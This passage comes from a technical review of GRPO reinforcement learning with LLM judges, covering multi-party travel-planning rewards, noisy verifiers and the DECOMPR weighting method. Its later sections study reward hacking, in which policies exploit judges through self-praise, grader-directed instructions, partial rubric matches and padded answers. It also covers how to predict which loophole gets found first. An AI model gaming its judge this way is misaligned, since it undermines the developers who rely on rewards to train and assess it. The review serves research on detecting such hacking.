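where σᵢ is the standard deviation of one traveller's utilities and σ is that of the sum. If the two travellers' utilities had a correlation of −0.5, the covariance would be −0.75 and the second traveller's correlation with the advantage would be −0.36. The update would then tend to favour plans that suited that traveller less.

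Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which subtracts each reward's mean and divides by that reward's standard deviation before adding the rewards together. In the example, this gives both travellers a correlation of 0.71. The method also cancels any stretching or shrinking of one party's scale, including a judge's tendency to pull the photographer's scores towards 6.

MO-GRPO can give too much influence to someone who barely minds which plan wins, as can rescaling each party's scores to run from 0 to 1. It can also magnify noise. If all four plans suit the second traveller equally but the judge's scores for them differ randomly by a few tenths, rescaling gives those differences as much influence as the photographer's real preferences.

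The experimental evidence comes from translation, where the competing rewards measure qualities of a text, not people's interests. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in the training, chose the trained model's translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, and GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time. GRPO also traded accuracy for readability in Sarashina, a Japanese model, but GPT-4o-mini still chose the trained model's translations over the original's 66% of the time.

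A similar trade-off appears in conversations between two simulated people. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge scores these conversations on seven qualities, including whether the characters achieve their goals and keep their secrets. Ordinary GRPO raised the main score from 0.277 to 0.423, but secret-keeping got worse during training. Differences in variance could have caused this, but Sun and colleagues do not claim that they did.

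### Are noisy rewards good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, make the most optimistic case. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, using unit tests as the reward, and corrupted some of the test results. In the main experiment, they selected each group of answers with a fixed probability and flipped every result in the selected groups. A model trained on clean rewards passed about 89% of tests on average. With flip probabilities up to 20%, the trained model scored within one percentage point of that baseline. At 30% it lost about two points, and at 40% performance fell substantially. The estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

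Noise that flips a whole group is unusually easy to tolerate. It reverses all the group's advantages, so with a flip probability of p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, or 60% of it when p is 20%. A judge's errors about individual plans are more like noise applied to each answer separately, which Plesner and colleagues found more damaging. At a noise rate of 10%, the best scores were 0.864 and 0.854 for two kinds of answer-level noise, compared with 0.891 and 0.893 for two kinds of group-level noise and 0.900 for clean rewards. Each answer-level figure comes from only two training runs.

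Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy was never trained with a verifier that made the same mistake every time. They say their results do not establish robustness to persistent biases. When they replaced the unit tests with real LLM judges, the results depended heavily on the judge. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871. The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the scores that judge gave kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but the run with the smaller judge is an example of reward hacking, which a later section examines.

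Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. Wrong answers then get an average reward of a and correct ones get 1 − b, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, in their model, GRPO still improves on the original policy as long as a + b is below 1, but settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would with clean rewards.

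A "strictly lower" success rate may be only slightly lower. In their formula, the loss arises because the reward is weakened relative to β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a starting success rate of 30%, a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and β = 1, the formula gives a final success rate of about 64%, compared with almost 100% for clean rewards. If β = 0.05, both are almost 100%. The theorem is therefore compatible with the small losses that Plesner and colleagues measured. The formula also assumes that every round of training finds the best available policy, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning from a limited number of noisy samples.

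The theory has a larger gap for judges, because El Mansouri and colleagues' model gives every wrong answer to a request the same chance of acceptance. A policy in that model gains nothing by adding a persuasive phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step", although the paper mentions judges that accept wrong solutions because of such phrases. The paper's correction uses estimates of a and b to adjust the updates, and it improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. To estimate those rates, a developer needs examples with known correct answers, and group plans don't have these answers.

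Even with a perfect judge, the advantages would contain some error. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that a group's mean is only an estimate of how well the policy does on a request, based on a few answers. According to Zheng and colleagues, the resulting bias depends on the request's difficulty. A small calculation shows how this can happen. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight answers, 43% of groups contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. In the other groups, the success rate averages about 18%, so a correct answer looks less exceptional than it is. On a request with a 90% success rate, the average in groups with mixed results is about 82%, so a correct answer looks more exceptional than it is. This bias affects how strongly training responds to hard and easy requests, but not how the answers in a group rank. It is probably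 a smaller problem for scores on a ten-point scale, since eight plans will seldom all get the same score.

### Judge accuracy and training results

Wang and colleagues tested whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy. They used GRPO to train the same phone agent with each of four reward sources and changed nothing else. The success rates below come from a rule-based checker and are averages over three evaluation seeds. The "best" columns show the saved version of the agent that did best.

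| Reward source | Accuracy against human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks | Final success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Accuracy predicted the order of the results, but the evidence is slim. There were only three LLM judges, and two of them had the same accuracy. The rule-based checker also had an unfair advantage because it supplied both the training reward and the final grades.

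GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges but made different kinds of error. Of the attempts GPT-5.2 marked as successes, 93.7% were successful, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did 2.7 percentage points better on the easy tasks, which fits the idea that rewarding failures does more harm than missing successes. However, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, and Wang and colleagues call the result suggestive. The weaker judge in Plesner and colleagues' experiment also accepted too many wrong answers, but it differed from the stronger judge in other ways.

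Two mistakes accounted for most of Qwen's 78 shared errors. In 27 cases the judges missed a condition of the task, such as choosing the nearest car park, and in another 27 they accepted a partly finished task. In group planning, a judge making the equivalent mistake would give a high score to a plan that serves only two of three travellers. Training on such scores would do little to teach a policy to serve the third, though no one has tested this with group plans.

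## Fixing the weights in advance in group travel planning

Only one study covered here trains policies on different multi-party rewards and compares how well they serve groups. In it, Zheng and colleagues test their own method, DECOMPR, which sets each traveller's weight before any plan is scored. The policy trained with DECOMPR did better than policies trained with three ordinary forms of judging, but the experiment cannot show whether the weights were the reason.

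### What GroupTravelBench measures

The comparison uses GroupTravelBench, Cheng and colleagues' set of 650 simulated planning tasks. In each task, a group of two to six people, such as a couple, college roommates or a three-generation family, wants to visit up to three Chinese cities over two to seven days. A language model plays each traveller, using a hidden table of about 23 preferences that Gemini-3-Flash generated from a real person's anonymized profile. The table sorts preferences into "must", "prefer", "avoid" and "reject", and sets limits on spending and daily activity. Each traveller's opening message reveals one to three preferences, and the planner has to ask about the rest.

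In 77% of the tasks, at least two travellers want incompatible things, and the hard tasks average 14 such conflicts. The planner can ask someone to compromise. Some of the simulated travellers will agree, at most twice each, and a program then changes their tables to match. The planner can also split the group for part of a day, but it loses one point for each extra subgroup, and everyone must share hotels and transport between cities.

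A program scores the final plan against each traveller's amended table. A plan earns two points for each satisfied "must" and one for each "prefer". It loses one point for including something on the "avoid" list and two for including something on the "reject" list or exceeding a limit. Leaving out a "must" loses no points. Because the program uses the amended tables, a plan also loses no points for going against a refusal that a traveller has given up. The program therefore scores a concession as a real change of mind, although travellers often concede without changing their minds.

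The benchmark has four rule-based measures:

- Group Utility = (sum of the travellers' utilities − splitting penalties) / number of travellers
- Group Fairness = 100 × lowest utility / highest utility
- Preference completeness is the percentage of the travellers' preferences that the planner has recorded correctly by the end.
- Plan validity is the percentage of plans that pass all nine feasibility checks.

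If three travellers stay together and have utilities of 8, 6 and 4, Group Utility is 18/3 = 6 and Group Fairness is 100 × 4/8 = 50. If they had to split into two subgroups once to get the same utilities, Group Utility would fall to 17/3, or about 5.67, and Group Fairness would stay at 50.

Group Fairness is easy to misread. If three travellers' utilities change from 8, 6 and 4 to 4, 4 and 4, the score rises from 50 to 100, although two travellers are worse off and nobody is better off. If the utilities change to 10, 8 and 6 instead, the score rises to 60, although the gaps between people stay the same. The ratio of lowest to highest utility also makes little sense when someone's utility is negative, which the scoring rules allow.

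Counting the people a plan serves badly would avoid some of these problems. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) does this for simulated meetings in which three language-model travellers negotiate a day trip. When their preferences conflicted instead of aligning, average satisfaction fell from 8.9 to 7.1 out of 10, while the share of travellers with a score of 4 or less rose from 0.7% to 11.3%. Reporting only the average would hide most of that harm. However, an LLM judge estimated the satisfaction scores, so they may contain the errors described in earlier sections.

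No model's plan validity exceeded 12%. Cheng and colleagues found that the most common fault by far was a missing entry for the journey between two activities in the same city. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model overall, made this mistake about 42,000 times in 1,950 runs, or more than 20 times per plan. Many invalid plans may therefore be usable by a traveller who can arrange local transport.

The benchmark's LLM judge is Gemini-3-Flash. It scores the handling of conflicts, the pace of the trip, invented facts, tool use and the quality of the planner's questions, each from 1 to 5. The same model then reviews its own reasoning and can reduce the score. It gave full marks to 98.4% of the verdicts, so the review changed very little.

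Cheng and colleagues also had three people score 100 of the conversations. The judge's scores differed from an individual annotator's by 0.77 points on average, while the annotators' scores differed from their median by 0.62. The median has the smallest possible average distance from three ratings, so the judge came close to the best possible result. But the average gap between pairs of three ratings is twice their average distance from the median, so two annotators differed by 1.24 points on average on a five-point scale, and there was little human agreement for the judge to match. The average error also doesn't show whether the judge ranked the conversations correctly, since a judge that always gave a 4 would have a small average error if most human ratings were near 4.

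For the training comparison, Zheng and colleagues report Group Utility, Group Fairness and preference completeness. A program calculates all three, so the comparison doesn't use this judge's scores.

### How DECOMPR calculates a reward

DECOMPR does the weighting once per request and the estimation once per plan.

1. Before the policy's plans are scored, a parser reads the request and the travellers' profiles. It lists each person's hard constraints, soft preferences and conflicts with others.
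2. Fixed rules turn each person's list into a difficulty score, dᵢ.
3. A formula converts the difficulty scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. For each plan, the method evaluates each traveller separately. It first uses facts that tools can verify and constraints that a program can check. A language model then judges the soft preferences and a short subjective checklist, which contributes at most 20%.
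5. A program multiplies each traveller's utility by the weight from step 3 and adds up the results. GRPO uses the total as the reward.

The difficulty score is

dᵢ = Σ α(c) over hard constraints + γ × Σ α(c) over soft preferences + β × sᵢ

where α(c) is a fixed score for how restrictive a constraint is and sᵢ measures how much traveller i's wishes conflict with other people's. The discounts γ and β lie between 0 and 1. The weights come from a softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into shares:

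wᵢ = exp(dᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(dⱼ/τ)

A small τ gives almost all the weight to the traveller with the highest difficulty score, and a very large τ makes the weights nearly equal.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three travellers, using γ = 0.5 and τ = 2. They give each constraint a restrictiveness of 1 and leave out the conflict term. The table adds the weights for τ = 5, the value they used in training.

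| Traveller | Hard constraints | Soft preferences | Difficulty | Weight, τ = 2 | Weight, τ = 5 | Utility of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, the plan scores (0.40 + 0.95 + 0.80)/3 = 0.72. With the weights for τ = 2, it scores 0.67 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.80 = 0.55, because it badly serves the traveller with the largest weight. With τ = 5, it scores 0.64.

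Lowering a plan's score has no effect under GRPO unless it changes how the plan compares with others. Suppose a second plan gives A 0.60 and the other two 0.70 each. With equal weights it scores 0.67, which is lower than the first plan. With τ = 2 it scores higher than the first plan, 0.63 to 0.55, and with τ = 5 it scores only slightly higher, 0.65 to 0.64.

The weights are meant to reflect sacrifice, which is how much better a solo trip would suit a traveller than the joint plan does. Calculating it would require a solo plan for each traveller, plus a joint plan to compare them with, so Zheng and colleagues use difficulty instead. They do not report whether difficulty predicts sacrifice. They take the idea from the bargaining theory of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, whose 1975 solution gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. A weighted sum does not guarantee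 that outcome, even with good weights.

Stability is not a reason to prefer these weights to equal ones. When Zheng and colleagues applied them to the consistency experiment's satisfaction scores, the variance for eight travellers was 0.75 with τ = 5 and 0.72 with equal weights. Any fixed weights prevent drift, and unequal ones give more influence to errors in the most heavily weighted traveller's score. The test reused scores from a judge without DECOMPR's tool and program checks, so nobody has measured the stability of the complete reward.

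### Training with four rewards

Zheng and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, and fine-tuned it on example conversations from the larger Qwen3.5-Plus. They then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO on 6,000 requests, in separate runs with different rewards. For each reward, they chose the best version of the model from the first 400 training steps and ran it three times on all 650 tasks.

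| Reward | Group Utility | Group Fairness | Preference completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.17 | 48.11 | 18% |
| Holistic scoring | 6.50 | 46.42 | 18% |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 | 18% |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 | 17% |
| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.82 | 19% |

DECOMPR beats holistic scoring by 0.57 points of utility per traveller, or about one more satisfied "prefer" for every two people. The policy trained with DECOMPR is still well below DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 10.47 without any training on the task.

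The lead is probably too large to come from chance in the evaluation. When Cheng and colleagues ran four other models three times each, the standard deviation of Group Utility was at most 0.17. But those repeats don't measure variation between training runs, and two runs with the same reward can produce different policies. Zheng and colleagues report one result for each reward, without confidence intervals, and don't state how they identified the best version of each policy or how many of the plans were valid. No independent group appears to have replicated the experiment.

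None of the rewards trained the policies to find out what people wanted. Preference completeness stayed below 20%, so the policies planned without having recorded most of the travellers' preferences.

The comparison with the base model is less reliable than the comparison between rewards. The base model's scores almost match those that Cheng and colleagues published for the untuned Qwen3-30B-A3B (a utility of 6.20 and a fairness of 48.6), so the first row of the table probably describes the model before it was fine-tuned on Qwen3.5-Plus's conversations. If it does, the other rows include the effects of both fine-tuning and GRPO.

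This matters for one of the paper's main claims. The policies trained with the three ordinary rewards all had lower fairness than the base model, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that noisy rewards led GRPO to raise utility at the expense of fairness. But Qwen3.5-Plus also has higher utility (8.63) and lower fairness (44.9) than the base model, so imitating it could have had the same effect. However, the trained policies moved no closer to Qwen3.5-Plus's preference completeness of 30%, so they may not have imitated it closely. Testing the model after fine-tuning but before GRPO would show which explanation is right.

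### What could explain DECOMPR's lead

DECOMPR differs from the other rewards in at least three ways. It evaluates each traveller separately, checks what it can before using a language model, and uses fixed, unequal weights. Zheng and colleagues did not train a policy with the same estimates but equal weights, so their results do not isolate the effect of the weights. Because Group Utility is an equal-weight average, unequal weights are unlikely to raise it, and better estimates are a more plausible cause of the gain.

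DECOMPR also resembles the test, Group Utility, more closely than the other rewards do. Group Utility checks the plan against each traveller's constraints and preferences, and DECOMPR does much the same. The rubric gives constraints less weight than credible information and a workable timetable, both of which Group Utility mostly ignores. A policy trained with the rubric could have improved in those two areas without scoring higher on Group Utility.

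Five researchers worked on both the benchmark and the method, so the two unsurprisingly rely on the same idea of what makes a good plan. The rule-based measures prevent one kind of favouritism, because no judge could prefer DECOMPR's plans for their style. A stronger test would be to use another team's benchmark or ask real groups which plan they would take.

The results do not support a simple link between stable scores and good training. Zheng and colleagues attribute the checklist's low utility to its unstable scores. By that reasoning, the rubric should have beaten holistic scoring, since its scores for groups of eight varied only about half as much. But it produced lower utility, 6.31 against 6.50. Both this gap and the checklist's may be due to chance.

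Zheng and colleagues also argue that DECOMPR's advantage grows with difficulty, as their theory of weight drift predicts. The table compares DECOMPR with holistic scoring.

| Tasks | Utility, holistic | Utility, DECOMPR | Utility gain | Fairness, holistic | Fairness, DECOMPR | Fairness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.34 | 5.94 | 0.60 (11%) | 58.5 | 60.1 | 1.6 (3%) |
| Medium | 6.68 | 7.35 | 0.67 (10%) | 45.2 | 49.6 | 4.4 (10%) |
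| Hard | 7.42 | 7.85 | 0.43 (6%) | 35.8 | 39.8 | 4.0 (11%) |

The utility gain is smallest on the hard tasks. The fairness gain grows steadily with difficulty only as a percentage, because the holistic policy's fairness falls as tasks get harder. In points, the fairness gain is slightly smaller on hard tasks than on medium ones.

Even the overall fairness gain may not mean that DECOMPR gave priority to the worst-served travellers, because better plans for everyone could account for nearly all of it. If we assume that average utility lies halfway between the utilities of the best-served and worst-served travellers, the overall scores imply that those utilities are roughly 8.9 and 4.1 with holistic scoring, and 9.4 and 4.7 with DECOMPR. Both rise by nearly 0.6 points, which improves the ratio between them because an equal rise is proportionally larger for the worst-served traveller.

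The same method gives 8.3 and 4.0 for the base model. DECOMPR's policy would then have added about 1.1 points for the best-served traveller and 0.7 for the worst-served. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' explanation that the weights stop the policy from satisfying only the travellers who are easy to serve. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it treats an average of many ratios as a single ratio. The weights could also still have helped on the hard tasks, where an equal rise would explain about 2.5 of the 4.0 points.

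### Should people who are harder to satisfy count more?

A policy trained on the group's average score can raise it more easily by pleasing someone who enjoys almost anything than by finding a route for someone who cannot hike, so it may neglect the second person. DECOMPR gives that person extra weight, so neglecting them lowers the score more. Its conflict term similarly protects one person whose wishes clash with those of the other five.

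But a need can be hard to satisfy without being important. A traveller with a long list of luxury requirements could get as much weight as one with medical needs, unless the restrictiveness scores distinguish between them. The weight also applies to everything a person wants, so the traveller who cannot hike would have more say over restaurants too, even though her mobility is irrelevant to that choice.

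This puts easygoing travellers at a disadvantage. In the three-traveller example, a gain for A can offset a loss for B up to 2.2 times as large when τ = 5, and up to 7.4 times as large when τ = 2. Extra weight also doesn't help a traveller whom no plan can satisfy. If A's utility were 0.40 under every plan, it would cancel out of the GRPO advantages, and the choice would depend only on B and C, with C still weighted more heavily than B.

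The formula also gives people a reason to misreport, as most rules for combining preferences do. The simplest way is to present a soft preference as a hard constraint. If B did this with both of her soft preferences, her weight would rise from 0.21 to 0.25 with τ = 5, and from 0.09 to 0.14 with τ = 2.

Adding demands is less reliable. Suppose a traveller's utility is the share of her requests that a plan meets, and B adds four hard constraints that every plan already satisfies. With τ = 5, her weight rises to 0.37, but each of her two real wishes now makes up a sixth of her utility instead of half, so the effect of each wish on the total score falls from about 0.11 to 0.06. With τ = 2, her weight rises to 0.42 and the effect of each wish increases from 0.045 to 0.07. Padding the list would help B only if the weights responded sharply to difficulty. The restrictiveness scores should discount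 trivial demands, but they cannot show whether a restrictive demand is sincere.

As with a judge that favours emphatic parties, problems are more likely after training, if the policy has learned to favour people who make many firm demands. Zheng and colleagues did not test for this.

### Putting requirements before preferences

A different way to protect needs is to ignore preferences until a plan meets the requirements. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TourPlanner*, use this approach for trips with a single user. Their reward is

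R = R_hard + g(η) × R_soft, where g(η) = 1 / (1 + exp(−28(η − 0.75)))

Here R_hard rewards feasibility, R_soft rewards qualities such as short routes and a good match with the user's tastes, and η measures how well the plan satisfies the hard constraints. The function g sets how much of the soft reward counts, which is 6% when η is 0.65, 50% when η is 0.75, and 94% when η is 0.85.

Wang and colleagues compared this gate with simply adding the two rewards, using a method closely related to GRPO to train a model that refines draft itineraries. With the gate, 88.7% of the refined plans met all the common-sense criteria, such as suitable visiting times and reasonable meal prices, compared with 67.9% for the plain sum. The overall pass rates were 56.1% with the gate and 47.5% with the sum. The plain sum produced more compact routes, which suggests that training improved a softer goal while reducing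 feasibility. About 55% of the drafts had passed before refinement, so the gate mainly kept training from making them worse.

With one user, the gate only determines which criteria come first, so these results do not show how it would handle conflicts between people. A group version would need a different measure of η. If eight travellers have three hard constraints each and a plan fails all three of one traveller's, it still satisfies 21 of the 24, so η is 0.875 and the gate lets through 97% of the soft reward. If η were instead the lowest share of constraints met for any traveller, it would be 0 here and the gate would close completely.

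That version would protect the traveller who cannot hike, and it would do so without giving her more say over restaurants. But anyone could block the soft reward with an impossible demand, and the policy would learn little about preferences as long as most of its plans failed someone's requirements. A developer could limit both problems by restricting the gate to a short list of needs, such as mobility, allergies and a spending limit, and scoring everything else with the weighted sum.

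## When the model learns to exploit the judge

The controlled experiments on reward hacking discussed below used single-user tasks, such as answering medical questions and solving mathematics problems, so extending their results to group plans is an inference. They are relevant because fixed weights, like DECOMPR's, still multiply estimates that come partly from a language model. If a policy can get a high estimate for a traveller without serving her, her weight only determines how much the policy gains. Such errors favour the same kinds of answer every time, so training doesn't average them out as it does random noise.

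### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. A judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

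where wₖ is a criterion's weight and gₖ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not.

Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The training judge's score is the proxy reward. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to score the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel's score is the reference reward, which had no influence on training.

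Mahmoud and colleagues measure hacking using the criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, counted by weight, that all three reference judges reject. If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and four of them are rejected by all three reference judges, the rate is 40%.

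| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel's majority | Criteria credited by the judge but not the panel, before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

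With the weak judge, the proxy reward kept rising while the reference reward levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher reference rewards in medicine, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise even when the number of undeserved credits stays the same. Suppose a policy gains 61 deserved and 39 undeserved credits early in training, then 21 deserved and 39 undeserved credits later. The rate rises from 39% to 65% because the policy is gaining fewer deserved credits. Some new credits are also due to chance, since the policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint. The growing gap between the proxy and reference rewards is therefore better evidence of hacking than the rate alone.

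Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the same conclusion. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The rates for the stronger judge are harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B's F1 scores were 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members' (79.4 to 81.3). It is therefore unclear which is right when GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, with scores of 76.3 and 74.5. Each combination of judge and subject also had only one training run.

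Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three types:

| Type of failure | Share | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | Credits a criterion with several requirements when the answer meets only some |
| Implicit treated as explicit | 34.6% | Assumes that the answer contains a claim or reason it never gives |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific point |

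The most common mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer had only one. The judge's instructions already told it to credit such criteria only if the answer met every part, so developers can't rely on a written warning to prevent this. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made each type of mistake in almost the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the failures come from rubric checking in general. However, one language model described each failure and another sorted the descriptions, so the similarity may partly reflect how those models classify mistakes.

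### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

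The rubric-free judges also scored each answer on several qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. By the end of training, the answers were 2.8 times as long as at the start.

The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. After training, answers satisfied 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. By a rough calculation, the first change added about 13 points (0.902 × 14.9) to a reward out of 100, and the second subtracted less than 0.2. A policy that added relevant facts along with a few false ones would lose almost no reward.

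This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The rubric-free judges were also prompted to score conciseness, among other qualities, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they made the judges more likely to prefer the original model's shorter answers, and no human raters repeated the comparison.

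A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best case, science with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the original.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Most judges have several flaws, and a developer may not have time to fix them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the flaw a policy exploits first can be predicted before training. Their judges decided whether an answer to a mathematics problem matched a known solution. They tested 14 types of worthless answer, including strings of symbols, unsupported claims to be correct, text written as instructions to the grader, and opening phrases with no solution after them.

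A policy can learn from a flaw only if it writes an answer that triggers the flaw and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's acceptance rate

Each of their training steps had 256 answers. If 2% of them have a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.4% of answers and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.9. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

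Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that contained the pattern, were wrong and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was first in six of these runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often was first in two.

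Acceptance rates did better at the easier task of separating patterns that the policy exploited at some point from those it never exploited, with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Auditing the judge alone can therefore identify most of the flaws that the policy will exploit, but it poorly predicts which ones the policy will exploit first.

In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. They recorded the predictions in advance, and the one based on exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all six runs. In another test, they blocked one pattern by rule and repeated the training. In the two runs where the blocked pattern had originally been exploited first, the model exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later. Fixing a single known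 flaw may therefore help a developer very little.

A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. One judge was 97.9% accurate, while the model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, however, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. Two of the planted patterns also fooled the fine-tuned judge more easily. This complicates the phone-agent results in an earlier section, where training with more accurate judges generally produced better agents.

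All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time. None occurred on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. GRPO's advantage formula helps explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If a worthless answer is the only one the judge accepts, q is 1/8 and the answer's advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, q is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. These values use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. Easy problems also increase the penalty for rejection, because a rejected worthless answer falls further below the group's mean. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts answers that contain it more often than the policy's other answers.

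The main weakness of the study is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on them. The experiments therefore show how training selects among flaws the policy can already reach, but not how often an ordinary policy would reach one. The original model wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760, and the runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Newer judges were also harder to fool, though not uniformly. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each planted answer at most 1.5% of the time, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of them on 85% of problems.

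Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in the judge instead. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer has a chosen feature. It records the score with and without the bonus, so researchers can see when the two diverge. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, hacking appeared in six of eight combinations of task and feature. The last column below gives each policy's score on a benchmark for its task.

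| Task | Feature the judge rewards | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
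| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The model trained without any bonus scored 33.3 on instructions and 47.4 on health questions. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most harm on both tasks.

Wang and colleagues define a flaw's discoverability as the time a policy takes to start exploiting it. They link discoverability to the odds ratio, which compares the odds that successful and unsuccessful answers contain the feature that exploits the flaw. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, so training that rewarded success initially discouraged it. Six runs can't establish the link firmly, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is before training, which was one of the two components of exposure in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Wang and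 colleagues themselves suggest rarity as the reason hacking did not appear in the other two runs.

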